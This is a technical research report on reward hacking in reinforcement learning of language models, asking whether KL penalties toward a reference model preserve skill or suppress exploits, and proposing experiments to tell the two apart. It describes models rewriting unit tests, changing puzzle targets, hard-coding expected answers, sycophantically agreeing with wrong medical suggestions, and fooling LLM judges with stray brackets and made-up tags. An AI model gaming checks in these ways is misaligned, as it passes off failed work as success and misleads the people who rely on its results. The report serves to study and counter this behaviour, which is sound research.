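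Roth and colleagues measure honest skill with a hack-free win rate, the share of games won among those in which the model did not cheat. Comparing models on this rate is risky because they also found that models cheat more on harder tasks. The games without cheating may therefore be disproportionately easy, which would inflate the rate for a model that cheats often. Closing the exploit and testing the model on every problem avoids this selection bias.

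### Honest reward delays gaming

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version of the work, added a medical-chat environment, and the later paper added one for writing biographies. Both are less clean than the coding task, because the medical model sometimes agreed with patients' wrong suggestions even before training, and the biography environment relies on language models to identify false facts. In the medical environment, agreeing with a wrong suggestion gets only half the reward of a correct answer, but the model still learned to do it. Agreement gets the highest reward available on questions the model can't answer correctly.

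The coding environment gives the most useful result for interpreting anchors. Wong and colleagues ran each condition for 400 steps with ten random seeds. On the standard problems, of which the model could initially solve about 20%, all ten runs without a monitor ended in reward hacking. On an easier set, of which it could initially solve 49%, six of the ten did. Across runs with and without a monitor, hacking began about 70 steps later on the easier set.

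Wu and Tang manipulated honest reward more directly by capping the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update. As they lowered the cap from 50 to 10, successful gaming began earlier in both models. The problems and the exploit stayed the same, so the scarcity of honest reward must have caused the earlier gaming.

A KL penalty that only preserves skills could therefore delay the exploit, perhaps past the end of the run, because the model would continue to earn plenty of reward by doing the task as intended. A later onset or a lower final rate of gaming doesn't by itself show that the penalty acted on the exploit directly.

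Onset also varies by chance. Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and used some of them to build a simulator that predicts when gaming will take over. The simulator tracks the probability that each prompt will produce a correct answer, a hack or something else. It starts from probabilities measured in the untrained model and adds an offset Δ to the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack. Leaving out a smoothing term, each step changes the offset by

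Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η(A·Δₜ + b)

where η scales with the learning rate, and A and b depend on which responses the policy has just sampled and how they scored. A hack on one prompt can therefore raise the probability of hacks on others.

The starting probabilities alone are not enough to predict onset, because some policies with a higher initial hacking rate took longer to reach it than policies with a lower one. The simulator therefore also needs a few real training runs to fit A and b. After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for eight unseen training set-ups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%.

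To set a benchmark for judging the simulator, Deng and colleagues ran each of the eight set-ups ten times and repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average, by chance alone. A comparison between five anchored runs and five unanchored ones could easily show a difference that large even if the anchor had no effect.

### How strong were the anchors?

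Most of these experiments used a KL penalty, but their comparisons do not isolate its effect. Wu and Tang set β to 0.001 in all the runs they compared. Wong and colleagues trained with KL regularisation and varied the monitors and the problems. *Countdown-Code* lists no KL coefficient among its training settings.

Deng and colleagues come closest to comparing penalty strengths. Their default β was 0.001, and they ran some training at 0.01, but they report when gaming began by model size, prompt order, learning rate and number of responses per prompt, not by β. They plan to release the logs, which would let others make the comparison. A difference in onset between the two strengths would still be ambiguous, because both of their environments had an available exploit and the KL penalty could have delayed gaming by preserving skill rather than by suppressing the exploit.

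Both values are also very weak for this environment. A program that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5, and one that passes earns 3.5. On a problem the model cannot solve, with the exploit at its starting rate of 0.09%, the odds formula gives a crossing point of β = 3/ln(1,110), or about 0.43. Deng and colleagues' larger value is about 40 times smaller. The calculation is rough because GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, but it suggests that these anchors were far too weak to suppress the exploit. Wu and Tang's run with Qwen3-4B, the model in *Steering RL Training*, also reached a 79% gaming rate at β = 0.001, but a result with such a weak anchor is little evidence of what a strong one would do.

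### A correct sum and a tampered test

*Countdown-Code* separates the proxy reward from the true reward more simply. The model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives a puzzle file and a test file, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the model's expression solves the original puzzle, which a few lines of code can check exactly. A response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack, whether the model rewrote the test or changed the target to a number it could reach.

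When the researchers trained eight models on the puzzle with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then added a step before the same reinforcement learning, fine-tuning models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as a developer without access to the true reward would. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks, in which o4-mini had tampered with the test when it could not find an answer.

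After fine-tuning, the models' own hacking rates were still close to zero. During reinforcement learning, the rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to 80–90%, and both exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

The hacks in the fine-tuning data caused Qwen2.5-7B's reward hacking. When the researchers removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward rose to about 0.78. They also tested three smaller models, keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and making 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples hacks. Hacking generally began later with 5% than with the higher shares.

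Fine-tuning also affected which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned on o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number instead. A detector built only for rewritten tests would have missed all of the smaller model's cheating, but comparing the two rewards catches both exploits.

In both models that learned to cheat without fine-tuning, the true reward levelled off as gaming began, and in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B it fell. The paper interprets the fall as models abandoning honest reasoning for an easier source of reward. Because the two changes coincided, the curves alone cannot show whether gaming displaced skill or skill began to decline first.

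### Swapping the reference

At the exact optimum, a policy games the reward more if its reference does. A proposed direct test is to train one policy anchored to a clean reference and another anchored to a reference that already uses the exploit. If the anchor suppresses exploits, the second policy should lose the protection against gaming but keep its skills. If the anchor only preserves skills, gaming should fall by about the same amount under both references.

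*Countdown-Code* comes closest to this design. It compared clean and contaminated starting models but did not vary the KL reference. The proposed test would start every run from the same clean model and vary only the reference in the KL term, because a policy that started out knowing the exploit might game more for that reason alone. A third group of runs, with no KL term, would show how much gaming there was to suppress.

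The two reference models need to be equally good at solving problems without the exploit. One way to do this is to fine-tune copies of the same model on equally large sets of examples, and to include exploits only for problems that the model fails anyway. The experimenters would then close the loophole and check that both copies solve the same share of problems.

The second reference must use the exploit often. On the unsolvable prompt from the worked example, with β = 0.5, the optimal policy uses the exploit in 0.7% of responses if the reference uses it in 0.1%, in 45% if the reference uses it in 10%, and in 88% if the reference uses it in 50%. If the second reference used the exploit only occasionally, the penalty would still suppress much of the exploit use, and an experimenter could mistake that for evidence of skill retention.

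A KL penalty toward a reference model that already exploits the loophole can train the policy to use the exploit, as well as permit it. The experimenters should therefore repeat that arm with the loophole closed and see whether the policy tampers even when tampering earns no reward. If the policy comes to rely on gaming the reward, it also gets less practice at solving the problems, which could erode its skill despite the penalty. Testing retention on unrelated tasks with no loophole, such as reading comprehension, would reduce that problem.

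### Flaws nobody planted

Experiments with planted exploits cannot show how an anchor would affect a model's use of unintended flaws. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their loopholes come with explicit labels, while hacks in deployment are likely to be diverse and hard to characterise. *Countdown-Code* covers only overt tampering within a single response, not schemes that an agent spreads over many steps.

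There is some evidence that a tendency to cheat carries over from one task to another. After reinforcement learning on the number puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B also cheated more often on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a judge model identified as cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The model also switched from rewriting the test to hard-coding the expected answers. Even if cheating transfers between tasks, a KL penalty that blocked one exploit would not necessarily block another.

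The choice of environments also introduces a bias, because researchers studying gaming keep the combinations of model and task that produce it within a practical training run. *Steering RL Training* removed problems that the model already solved every time, partly so that the set would be hard enough to induce hacking in a reasonable number of steps. EleutherAI focused on the GPT-OSS models after fine-tuning experiments showed that they generalised cheating more readily than Qwen3. The size of an anchor's benefit in such an environment is therefore not an estimate of its benefit in ordinary training.

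Requiring the exploit to be rare at the start makes its onset easy to date, but it also gives an anchor the best chance of working. The starting model already triggered the natural grading errors that Zhang studied. An anchor to that model would tend to preserve the wrong programs that triggered them, even if the same anchor had eliminated a planted exploit.

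## Opening and closing the exploit, with and without an anchor

Experimenters can separate skill retention from exploit suppression by running the same training four times, with the exploit open or closed and with or without the anchor. They measure the true reward in all four runs, whatever reward they train on.

| | Exploit closed | Exploit open |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | C₀ | O₀ |
| Anchor | C₁ | O₁ |

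Each symbol stands for a policy's true score. With the exploit closed, the policy has nothing to game, so the anchor can change the true score in only three ways. It can preserve skills (R), make optimisation steadier (G, for general regularisation) and hold back learning (L):

C₁ − C₀ = R + G − L

With the exploit open, the anchor may also raise the true score by suppressing the exploit (S):

O₁ − O₀ = R + G − L + S

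Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

S = (O₁ − O₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction. In the earlier example of 100 programming problems, the anchored policy solved 55 and the unanchored one 40. If closing the exploit left those scores unchanged, the interaction would be zero, and none of the anchor's 15-point benefit would come from suppressing the exploit. If both policies solved 55 once the exploit was closed, the interaction would be 15 points, and suppression would account for the whole benefit.

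The subtraction works only if R, G and L are the same in both columns, which is doubtful. A policy that spends its training gaming the reward learns less of the task, so there is less learning for the anchor to hold back. Gaming may also move the policy further from the reference and erode more skill, leaving more for the anchor to preserve. Either difference would make the interaction larger than the real suppression effect. The interaction can also be smaller than the real effect. If an exploit soon earns full reward on every response, no response scores above average, training stalls, and the policy may forget less than it would have with the exploit closed.

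Few published experiments fill all four cells. *Steering RL Training* opened and closed the loophole in its LeetCode environment but did not compare anchored and unanchored runs. Ackermann and colleagues filled all four cells, although they designed their experiment to promote a different method.

### A judge that brackets could fool

They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In one version, a rule compared the policy's final answer with the known answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acted as judge and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The judge saw the correct solution as well as the policy's reasoning and answer, so it could in principle have just compared the two final answers.

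The judge was easy to fool anyway. Without regularisation, the smaller policy began to output excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy on the test problems peaked early. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2025) had already found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges can accept empty openers such as "Thought process:" as correct answers, with false-positive rates as high as 80%.

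The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test problems. Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation as a replacement for the KL penalty.

| Model | Training | Rule (exploit closed) | Judge (exploit open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 1.5B | No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| 1.5B | KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| 1.5B | Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B | None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
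| 0.5B | No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B | KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% |
| 0.5B | Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% |

For the larger model, the KL penalty lowered accuracy by 0.5 points with the rule and raised it by 53.6 points with the judge, an interaction of 54.1 points. For the smaller model, it lowered accuracy by 7.9 points with the rule and raised it by 3.5 points with the judge, an interaction of 11.4 points. Ackermann and colleagues published the accuracies but not the interactions, which were calculated for this report.

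In the same results, replacing the rule with the judge lowered the larger model's score by 71.0 points without the anchor and 16.9 with it, so the anchor prevented about three quarters of the loss. For the smaller model, the anchor reduced the loss only from 31.4 points to 20.0.

At 1.5B, preserving the starting model's skills cannot explain the anchor's whole benefit. Preservation alone would have kept the policy at 37.5% instead of letting it fall to 1.9%, but the anchored policy reached 55.5%. The additional 18 points are new learning, so the judge still provided a useful training signal for a policy near the reference. The unanchored policy may have learned as much early in its run and then lost it, so the anchor may also have preserved some newly learned skills.

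The smaller model's 11.4-point interaction is much weaker evidence of suppression than its size suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained the model with three random seeds per cell, and their standard deviations imply a 95% interval of very roughly 4 to 19 points. But the 3.5-point gain from the anchor with the judge is within chance variation, and most of the interaction comes from the 7.9 points lost to the anchor with the rule. Counting those points as suppression assumes that the anchor held back just as much learning with the judge, where the policy was learning far less. If it held back none there, and had no other effect with either the judge or the rule, suppression would account for only 3.5 points.

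For the larger model, by contrast, the interaction is too big for a small error in L to matter, but the variation between seeds is not reported. Runs in the multiplication experiments differed widely by seed alone, so a single collapse to 1.9% could be typical or unusually bad.

### What else could produce 54 points

Gradient regularisation is the best reason to be cautious about the anchor's role. It penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards parameters where small changes barely affect the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that this length measures how sensitive the reward is to the parameters, not whether the rewarded answers are correct. The method uses no reference policy, yet the same calculation gives interactions of 63.1 points for the larger model and 16.2 for the smaller. A large interaction is therefore possible without any pull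 towards a reference. The KL penalty may have worked by keeping the policy near its starting point, or by stabilising training that the judge had made unstable.

The experimental settings also leave the question open. Ackermann and colleagues carried β = 0.05 over from their experiments with reward models and did not tune it on GSM8K, so the anchor's strength was not chosen to improve its score here, but the effect of a stronger or weaker anchor is unknown. They also do not report how far each GSM8K policy had moved from the reference. Because the smaller unanchored policy's accuracy peaked early, stopping that run sooner would have provided some of the anchor's benefit.

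The rule did not completely close the exploit either. In both columns, the policy could earn up to 3 points for formatting but at most 2 for correctness. Ackermann and colleagues found that the smaller unregularised policy focused too much on formatting, which they describe as a kind of reward hacking. If the anchor restrained this behaviour, the closed-column effect already includes some suppression, and the interaction underestimates it.

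They use the same term for a result on MATH, a harder set of problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a rule and no regularisation kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, while its accuracy on the hardest group fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. The term fits less well here, because the drop could just as well be skill loss.

The 1.9% score, far below the starting model's 37.5%, is ambiguous too. The policy could have lost the ability to solve the problems, or it could still have that ability and write brackets instead. If the exploit displaced the skill, an anchor that blocked the exploit would also have preserved the skill, and the interaction includes both effects. The interaction also compares accuracies, not gaming rates. Ackermann and colleagues describe the brackets and tags but do not count them, so it is unknown how often the anchored policy exploited the judge.

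The exact optimum suggests one reason why the anchor helped the larger model more. If the judge gives the exploit the full 2 points and an honest failure none, then at β = 0.05 the exploit's odds against failure grow by a factor of e⁴⁰. An anchor this weak would do practically nothing on problems that the policy cannot solve. It can help where a correct answer earns the same score as the exploit, because the policy then keeps the reference's odds between the two. The larger reference solved 37.5% of the problems and the smaller one 3.0%, so the larger had many more correct answers to compete with the exploit. This is only a guess from two models, and testing it would require knowing how often each reference produced the exploit before training.

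A KL penalty does not reliably stop a policy from exploiting a weak judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, without a penalty and with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. When evaluated with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, all five policies showed similar reward hacking. The sweep included no runs with the exploit closed, so it cannot be used to estimate the interaction. But if O₁ − O₀ is about zero, the anchor can have suppressed the exploit only if it also held back enough learning to roughly cancel the benefit.

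### A third column for noise

Unlike the rule, the judge also makes ordinary mistakes. An anchor might help a policy trained on a noisy reward even if there were nothing to exploit, and in the two-by-two design that help would look like suppression.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random grading errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other feature of the response, such as a keyword or the answer's layout. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors during training, but random errors give it no pattern to learn.

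*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of a checker's errors depends on their type. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning, but the models ended at about the same accuracy as with an accurate checker. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, progress stopped early. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every response, which left the models little to learn from.

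How much a rewarded keyword reduced accuracy depended on whether the behaviour that came with it helped or hurt the arithmetic. When the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off below that of clean training. When the keyword was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as the supposed output, and its accuracy fell to near zero.

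Adding a noise-only column would therefore make the GSM8K comparison much cleaner. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of the starting model's wrong answers and rejects 10% of its correct ones. The experimenters would train a third pair of policies, one with the anchor and one without, on the rule's verdicts, randomly flipped at those rates. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the errors scale the learning signal by 1 − 0.30 − 0.10, or 0.6. The new column would start out as noisy as the judge but contain nothing to exploit. Subtracting the anchor's effect in this column, instead of its effect with the clean rule, would keep the anchor's help with noise out of the estimate of suppression.

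The match would hold only at the start, because the judge's error rate rises as the policy learns to fool it. The experiment should measure that rise too. *Rate or Fate?* argues that no anchor can make the judge useful for training once it accepts wrong answers at least as often as correct ones.

Experimenters should run the two-by-two comparison on exploit use as well as accuracy, because a model can regain true reward while still using an open exploit. Egashira and colleagues also tried using the exact checker on some training steps and the corrupted one on the rest. In the runs that had levelled off, using the exact checker once every ten steps restored most of the lost accuracy. In most cases, however, the models kept the rewarded pattern and learned to produce it alongside correct reasoning. An anchor could likewise improve accuracy without removing the exploit.

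### Leaky tests without an anchor

Zhang's coding experiment covers only the two unanchored cells, but much more carefully. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the tasks, the number of seeds and steps, and the criterion for a harmful effect before seeing any results.

Both arms trained with five seeds each on the 250 Python tasks mentioned earlier, which come from the MBPP benchmark. The leaky arm rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's few original tests. The hardened arm rewarded programs that passed a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang then scored both arms on 292 tasks that neither had trained on, using the larger, automatically generated kind of test suite.

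In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the hardened arm finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The preregistered criterion was that the leaky tests should lower performance by less than 1.5 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop was 0.75. The bound was also below 1.5 in the other two models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, but not for Llama in Zhang's analysis of the MBPP tasks alone.

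The leaky arm still collected 8.37 points more reward than the hardened arm during training. A developer watching only the training curves would have mistaken this for a gain in skill.

The small gap offers limited reassurance because there was little learning to lose. Both arms improved on the starting model by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks, and by less on the other held-out tasks. A loss of 1.5 points would have been more than half of the MBPP gain.

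There may also be some harm that the average doesn't show. The hardened arm led by 1.60 points on 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were known to be leaky, and by 0.03 points on 81 clean tasks. But Zhang made this split after seeing the data, five tasks account for most of the difference, and the sign was reversed in DeepSeek-Coder.

The hardened tests also had faults. On one task, the benchmark's reference solution has a bug, and 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. The hardened arm therefore replaced some false acceptances with false rejections. Similar faults complicated the audit of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. The first estimate was that 69% of these programs were actually wrong, and it fell to the 48% given earlier as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

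### What the starting model already wrote

About 15% of the rewarded programs in the leaky arm failed the extra tests. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the policy had learned to exploit the weak tests. It might have found new ways to pass them, or kept making its old mistakes, which the weak tests still accepted.

Zhang separated these possibilities by auditing the models before training. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and measured what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This fraction predicted where wrong programs would earn reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Both comparisons were preregistered.

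In a later base-model control, Zhang picked 11 tasks on which trained models kept producing a characteristic wrong output. Zhang then sampled new programs from the three untrained models and kept only those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks, these programs produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models did.

The comparison depends on applying the same filter to the trained and untrained models. On one task, 97% of the trained models' rewarded failures gave the characteristic output, compared with 100% of the untrained models' rewarded failures. Without the filter, the figure for the untrained models is 40% of all programs, which would make the output look learned.

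This control is weaker evidence than the preregistered results because Zhang designed it after seeing the data, and because the count of 9 becomes 7 or 10 under other ways of averaging. On at least four of the 11 tasks, the audit had also classed most of the failing programs as acceptable, ambiguous or just slow. The control shows that the rewarded outputs existed before training, but not all of them were errors.

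Training could have amplified the mistakes. In 12% to 14% of the groups of sampled programs that contained a rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the extra tests, so the update reinforced only those failures. Yet such groups became no more common over 400 steps. Zhang then preregistered new 800-step runs with DeepSeek-Coder and Llama and again found no growth. The DeepSeek-Coder result is fairly strong, but Zhang would probably have missed a rise of about four points in the Llama runs.

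Sampling the starting model shows whether an anchor could suppress a given mistake. If the starting model already makes the mistake as often as the trained policy does, pulling the policy towards that model will not reduce it. The same check would be easy to run on the GSM8K models by sampling the untrained policies, showing their answers to the judge, and counting the wrong ones that it accepts. If brackets and stray tags hardly ever appeared, suppression would become a much better explanation of the 54 points.

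### Adding an anchor to both arms

Adding anchored versions of the leaky and hardened arms would complete Zhang's design. In the hardened arm, the anchor's effect would estimate R + G − L for a coding model. The interaction on held-out accuracy would probably be too small to detect. The leaky tests lowered the unanchored model's accuracy by about 0.20 points, and probably by no more than 0.75. An anchor cannot recover more than that loss unless it makes leaky training better than hardened training. The interaction combines the noise of two gaps between leaky and hardened arms, so detecting a 0.20-point interaction would take dozens of seeds per arm.

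The share of rewarded programs that are wrong would be more informative. If the filter account holds, an anchored policy keeps the reference's share on each task, so an anchor should change little in Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama, where the share stayed flat without one. In DeepSeek-Coder, where the share declined slightly, an anchor might keep it higher. Li and colleagues saw that kind of harm in their multiplication task, and they warn that the KL penalty is "not a free defense". If an anchor instead pushed the share well below the reference's on each task, the filter account would be incomplete.

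Experimenters could learn more from the same runs by adding to the 250 tasks an exploit that the starting model almost never uses, such as a test function it can overwrite. They could then compare the planted exploit with natural errors in the same model, under the same anchor and amount of training. If anchors suppress only what the reference rarely does, a strong enough anchor should reduce use of the planted exploit and leave the natural errors roughly unchanged.

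## Comparing gaming at matched KL

Two runs with the same number of training steps can move different distances from the reference policy. A KL penalty slows this movement, so after 400 steps a policy trained with the penalty has had less chance to learn an exploit or forget what it knew. If it games the reward less and solves more problems than a policy trained without the penalty for 400 steps, the shorter distance could explain both results. Stopping the run without the penalty at step 150 might have worked just as well.

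The KL divergence also puts a hard limit on gaming. Suppose the reference uses an exploit in a fraction q of its responses and the trained policy uses it in a fraction p. Whatever else training has changed, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at least

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ]

In the LeetCode environment of *Steering RL Training*, the share of responses that tampered with the tests rose from 0.09% to about 93%. A change that large requires a KL divergence of at least 6.3 nats from the reference policy. A policy 2 nats from the reference can tamper in at most about 38% of its responses. So if an anchor holds one policy to 2 nats while an unanchored policy reaches 10 nats, a large difference in gaming is not evidence that the anchor specifically suppresses exploits.

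Training steps are an unreliable unit for comparing runs, even without a KL penalty. Deng and colleagues started every run from the same policy, but hacking began at very different points when they changed the learning rate, the number of sampled responses or the order of the prompts. The gap in KL between runs with and without a penalty also grows during training. In the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, KL rose roughly with the square of the step count when there was no penalty, and levelled off when the penalty was strong. A comparison at step 1,000 would therefore overstate the penalty's benefit more than a comparison at step 200.

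### How to match two runs

The remedy is to plot both runs against KL divergence from the original reference instead of time. The experimenters save checkpoints throughout each run and have every checkpoint answer the same prompts. For each checkpoint, they measure the KL divergence, the true reward, and the gaming rate among all responses. They can then read off the true reward and gaming rate at any KL that both runs reached, interpolating between checkpoints where necessary.

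Suppose an unanchored run games in 10% of responses at a KL of 4 nats, 40% at 9 nats, and 70% at 20 nats, where it ends. An anchored run levels off at 6 nats and games in 18% of responses. The final policies differ by 52 percentage points. But linear interpolation between the unanchored run's checkpoints at 4 and 9 nats gives 22% at 6 nats, so the difference at matched KL is only 4 points. Interpolating on the square root of KL gives 23.5% instead, which raises the difference to 5.5 points. When the choice of scale changes the result that much, the checkpoints are too far apart.

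With several random seeds, it is safer to interpolate within each run and then average, because averaging by step first would mix policies at different KLs from the starting policy. The comparison covers only the KL range that both runs reach, and the anchored run in the example has no data beyond 6 nats. Repeating that run at several penalty strengths extends the range. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used several penalty strengths to compare two training algorithms, plotting each final policy's reward-model score on held-out prompts against its KL from the starting policy. The two algorithms looked the same apart from noise. A study of gaming would also need to plot the true reward, because the reward model's score alone isn't enough to detect a policy that exploits the reward model's errors.

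### One curve for every penalty

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the measurements that later work builds on. Their gold reward model, which stood in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90% of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The main policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters. Because the gold model could easily score any number of responses, they could track the true reward throughout each run.

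They optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference, keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and never updates the model. They measured distance as d = √KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance: for small changes, doubling the change in the policy roughly quadruples the KL. The gold score R, relative to the starting policy, followed two simple curves:

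Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a and b are fitted constants that differ between methods and between proxies. Roughly, a describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger d.

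Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve cannot be right very close to the start of training, where its slope against √KL becomes infinite. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, true reward can rise no faster than in proportion to √KL.

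Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate sweep, the researchers varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Every run followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and a stronger penalty only made the policy stop earlier on that curve, which is why they liken the penalty to early stopping. Each policy trained with a penalty had about the same KL and gold score as some checkpoint from the run without one.

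At a given KL, the anchored policies had higher proxy scores than the unanchored ones, with no measurable gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the two scores as a sign of how far a policy has exploited the proxy. By that measure, the anchored policies exploited it more at matched KL.

One possible reason is that the optimal KL-penalized policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the reference, and the objective doesn't require the extra reward to come from real improvement.

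The penalty may still have limited exploitation by keeping the policy close to the reference, and it must have done so wherever it kept the policy close enough. The sweep found no benefit beyond that.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. They also note that even the runs without a KL penalty were indirectly slowed in moving away from the starting policy, because their algorithm, PPO, discourages each update from moving far from a recent copy of the policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they don't know why.

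They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they did not count exploits. A falling gold score can reflect lost ability as well as gaming. The study is good evidence about the penalty's net effect on true reward in one setting, but weaker evidence about whether the penalty preserves skills or suppresses exploits.

### Does distance decide the outcome?

If true reward depended only on KL, a KL penalty could never beat early stopping. Later studies also find that true reward rises and then falls as KL grows, but they find policies with similar KL and quite different results.

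*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). A coefficient β in the loss controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

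The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a small β often peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the fit may not be evidence for the curve's logarithmic term. The position of the curve depended on the model and the method. At the same β, the smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and its win rate began to fall almost at once, while the largest model's win rate barely fell under IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss.

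Rafailov and colleagues had no arm without a KL penalty, because the methods they tested build the penalty into the loss. In policies with a smaller KL budget, they found that a response's length was a better predictor of how much more likely training had made it. Much of the change in a policy near the reference may be a crude habit such as writing longer summaries, so a small KL does not show that the change is harmless.

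The clearest evidence against a single curve comes from summarisation experiments by Ackermann and colleagues. They published no KL measurements for their separate work on GSM8K. The summarisation experiments used Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some runs, they replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. They plotted gold score against KL from the initial model, so resetting the reference did not shrink the measured distance.

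For Pythia 1B, resetting beat every fixed β on this plot. After tuning, the model with resets won 78.1% of the gold model's comparisons against the reference summaries, while the model with a fixed reference won 62.2%. Resets also helped Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, but not Qwen2.5-1.5B, which won 82.0% with them and 82.5% without.

The exact solution predicts no such advantage, because five converged stages at β = 0.3 give the same policy as one at β = 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues ran both versions. Around step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, as predicted, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Lowering β on a schedule while keeping the original reference recovered only part of the difference. Ackermann and colleagues think resets act as indirect gradient regularisation and keep training where the proxy is more accurate.

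So how a policy reaches a given KL can matter as well as the KL itself. But every run on this plot had some kind of anchor, so the experiment does not show that an anchored policy beats an unanchored one at matched KL. Resets also need many more gradient steps, and longer stages between them worked better, so some of the benefit requires more training.

Two other recent papers also found different outcomes at similar KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) rewarded the policy for varied output instead of penalising its distance from a reference. KL grew steadily in Pythia 1B and 6.9B without immediate collapse, but the 2.8B model over-optimised severely at similar KL values. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on several visual rewards and adjusted the learning rate to hit a fixed KL target at each update. This matches how fast the policies change during training, rather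 than matching them afterwards. Some of the final policies were almost equally far from the initial one, and distance did not explain why their results differed.

Experimenters can also match runs on reward or diversity rather than KL. *iADD* (2026), a paper on image generators, compared several methods on image diversity at a fixed reward, and on reward at a fixed diversity. Adding a KL penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but the results were still worse than those of the paper's own method without a KL penalty.

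All these studies compare rewards, methods or model sizes. A plot of gaming rate against KL for a planted exploit, with and without an anchor, would be more direct evidence.

### Best-of-n as a ruler and a control

Nats are hard to picture. Best-of-n sampling gives them a scale, because its distance from the reference has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. A policy 1.84 nats from its reference has therefore moved about as far as it would by drawing 16 responses and keeping the best. The table also gives the formula for the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

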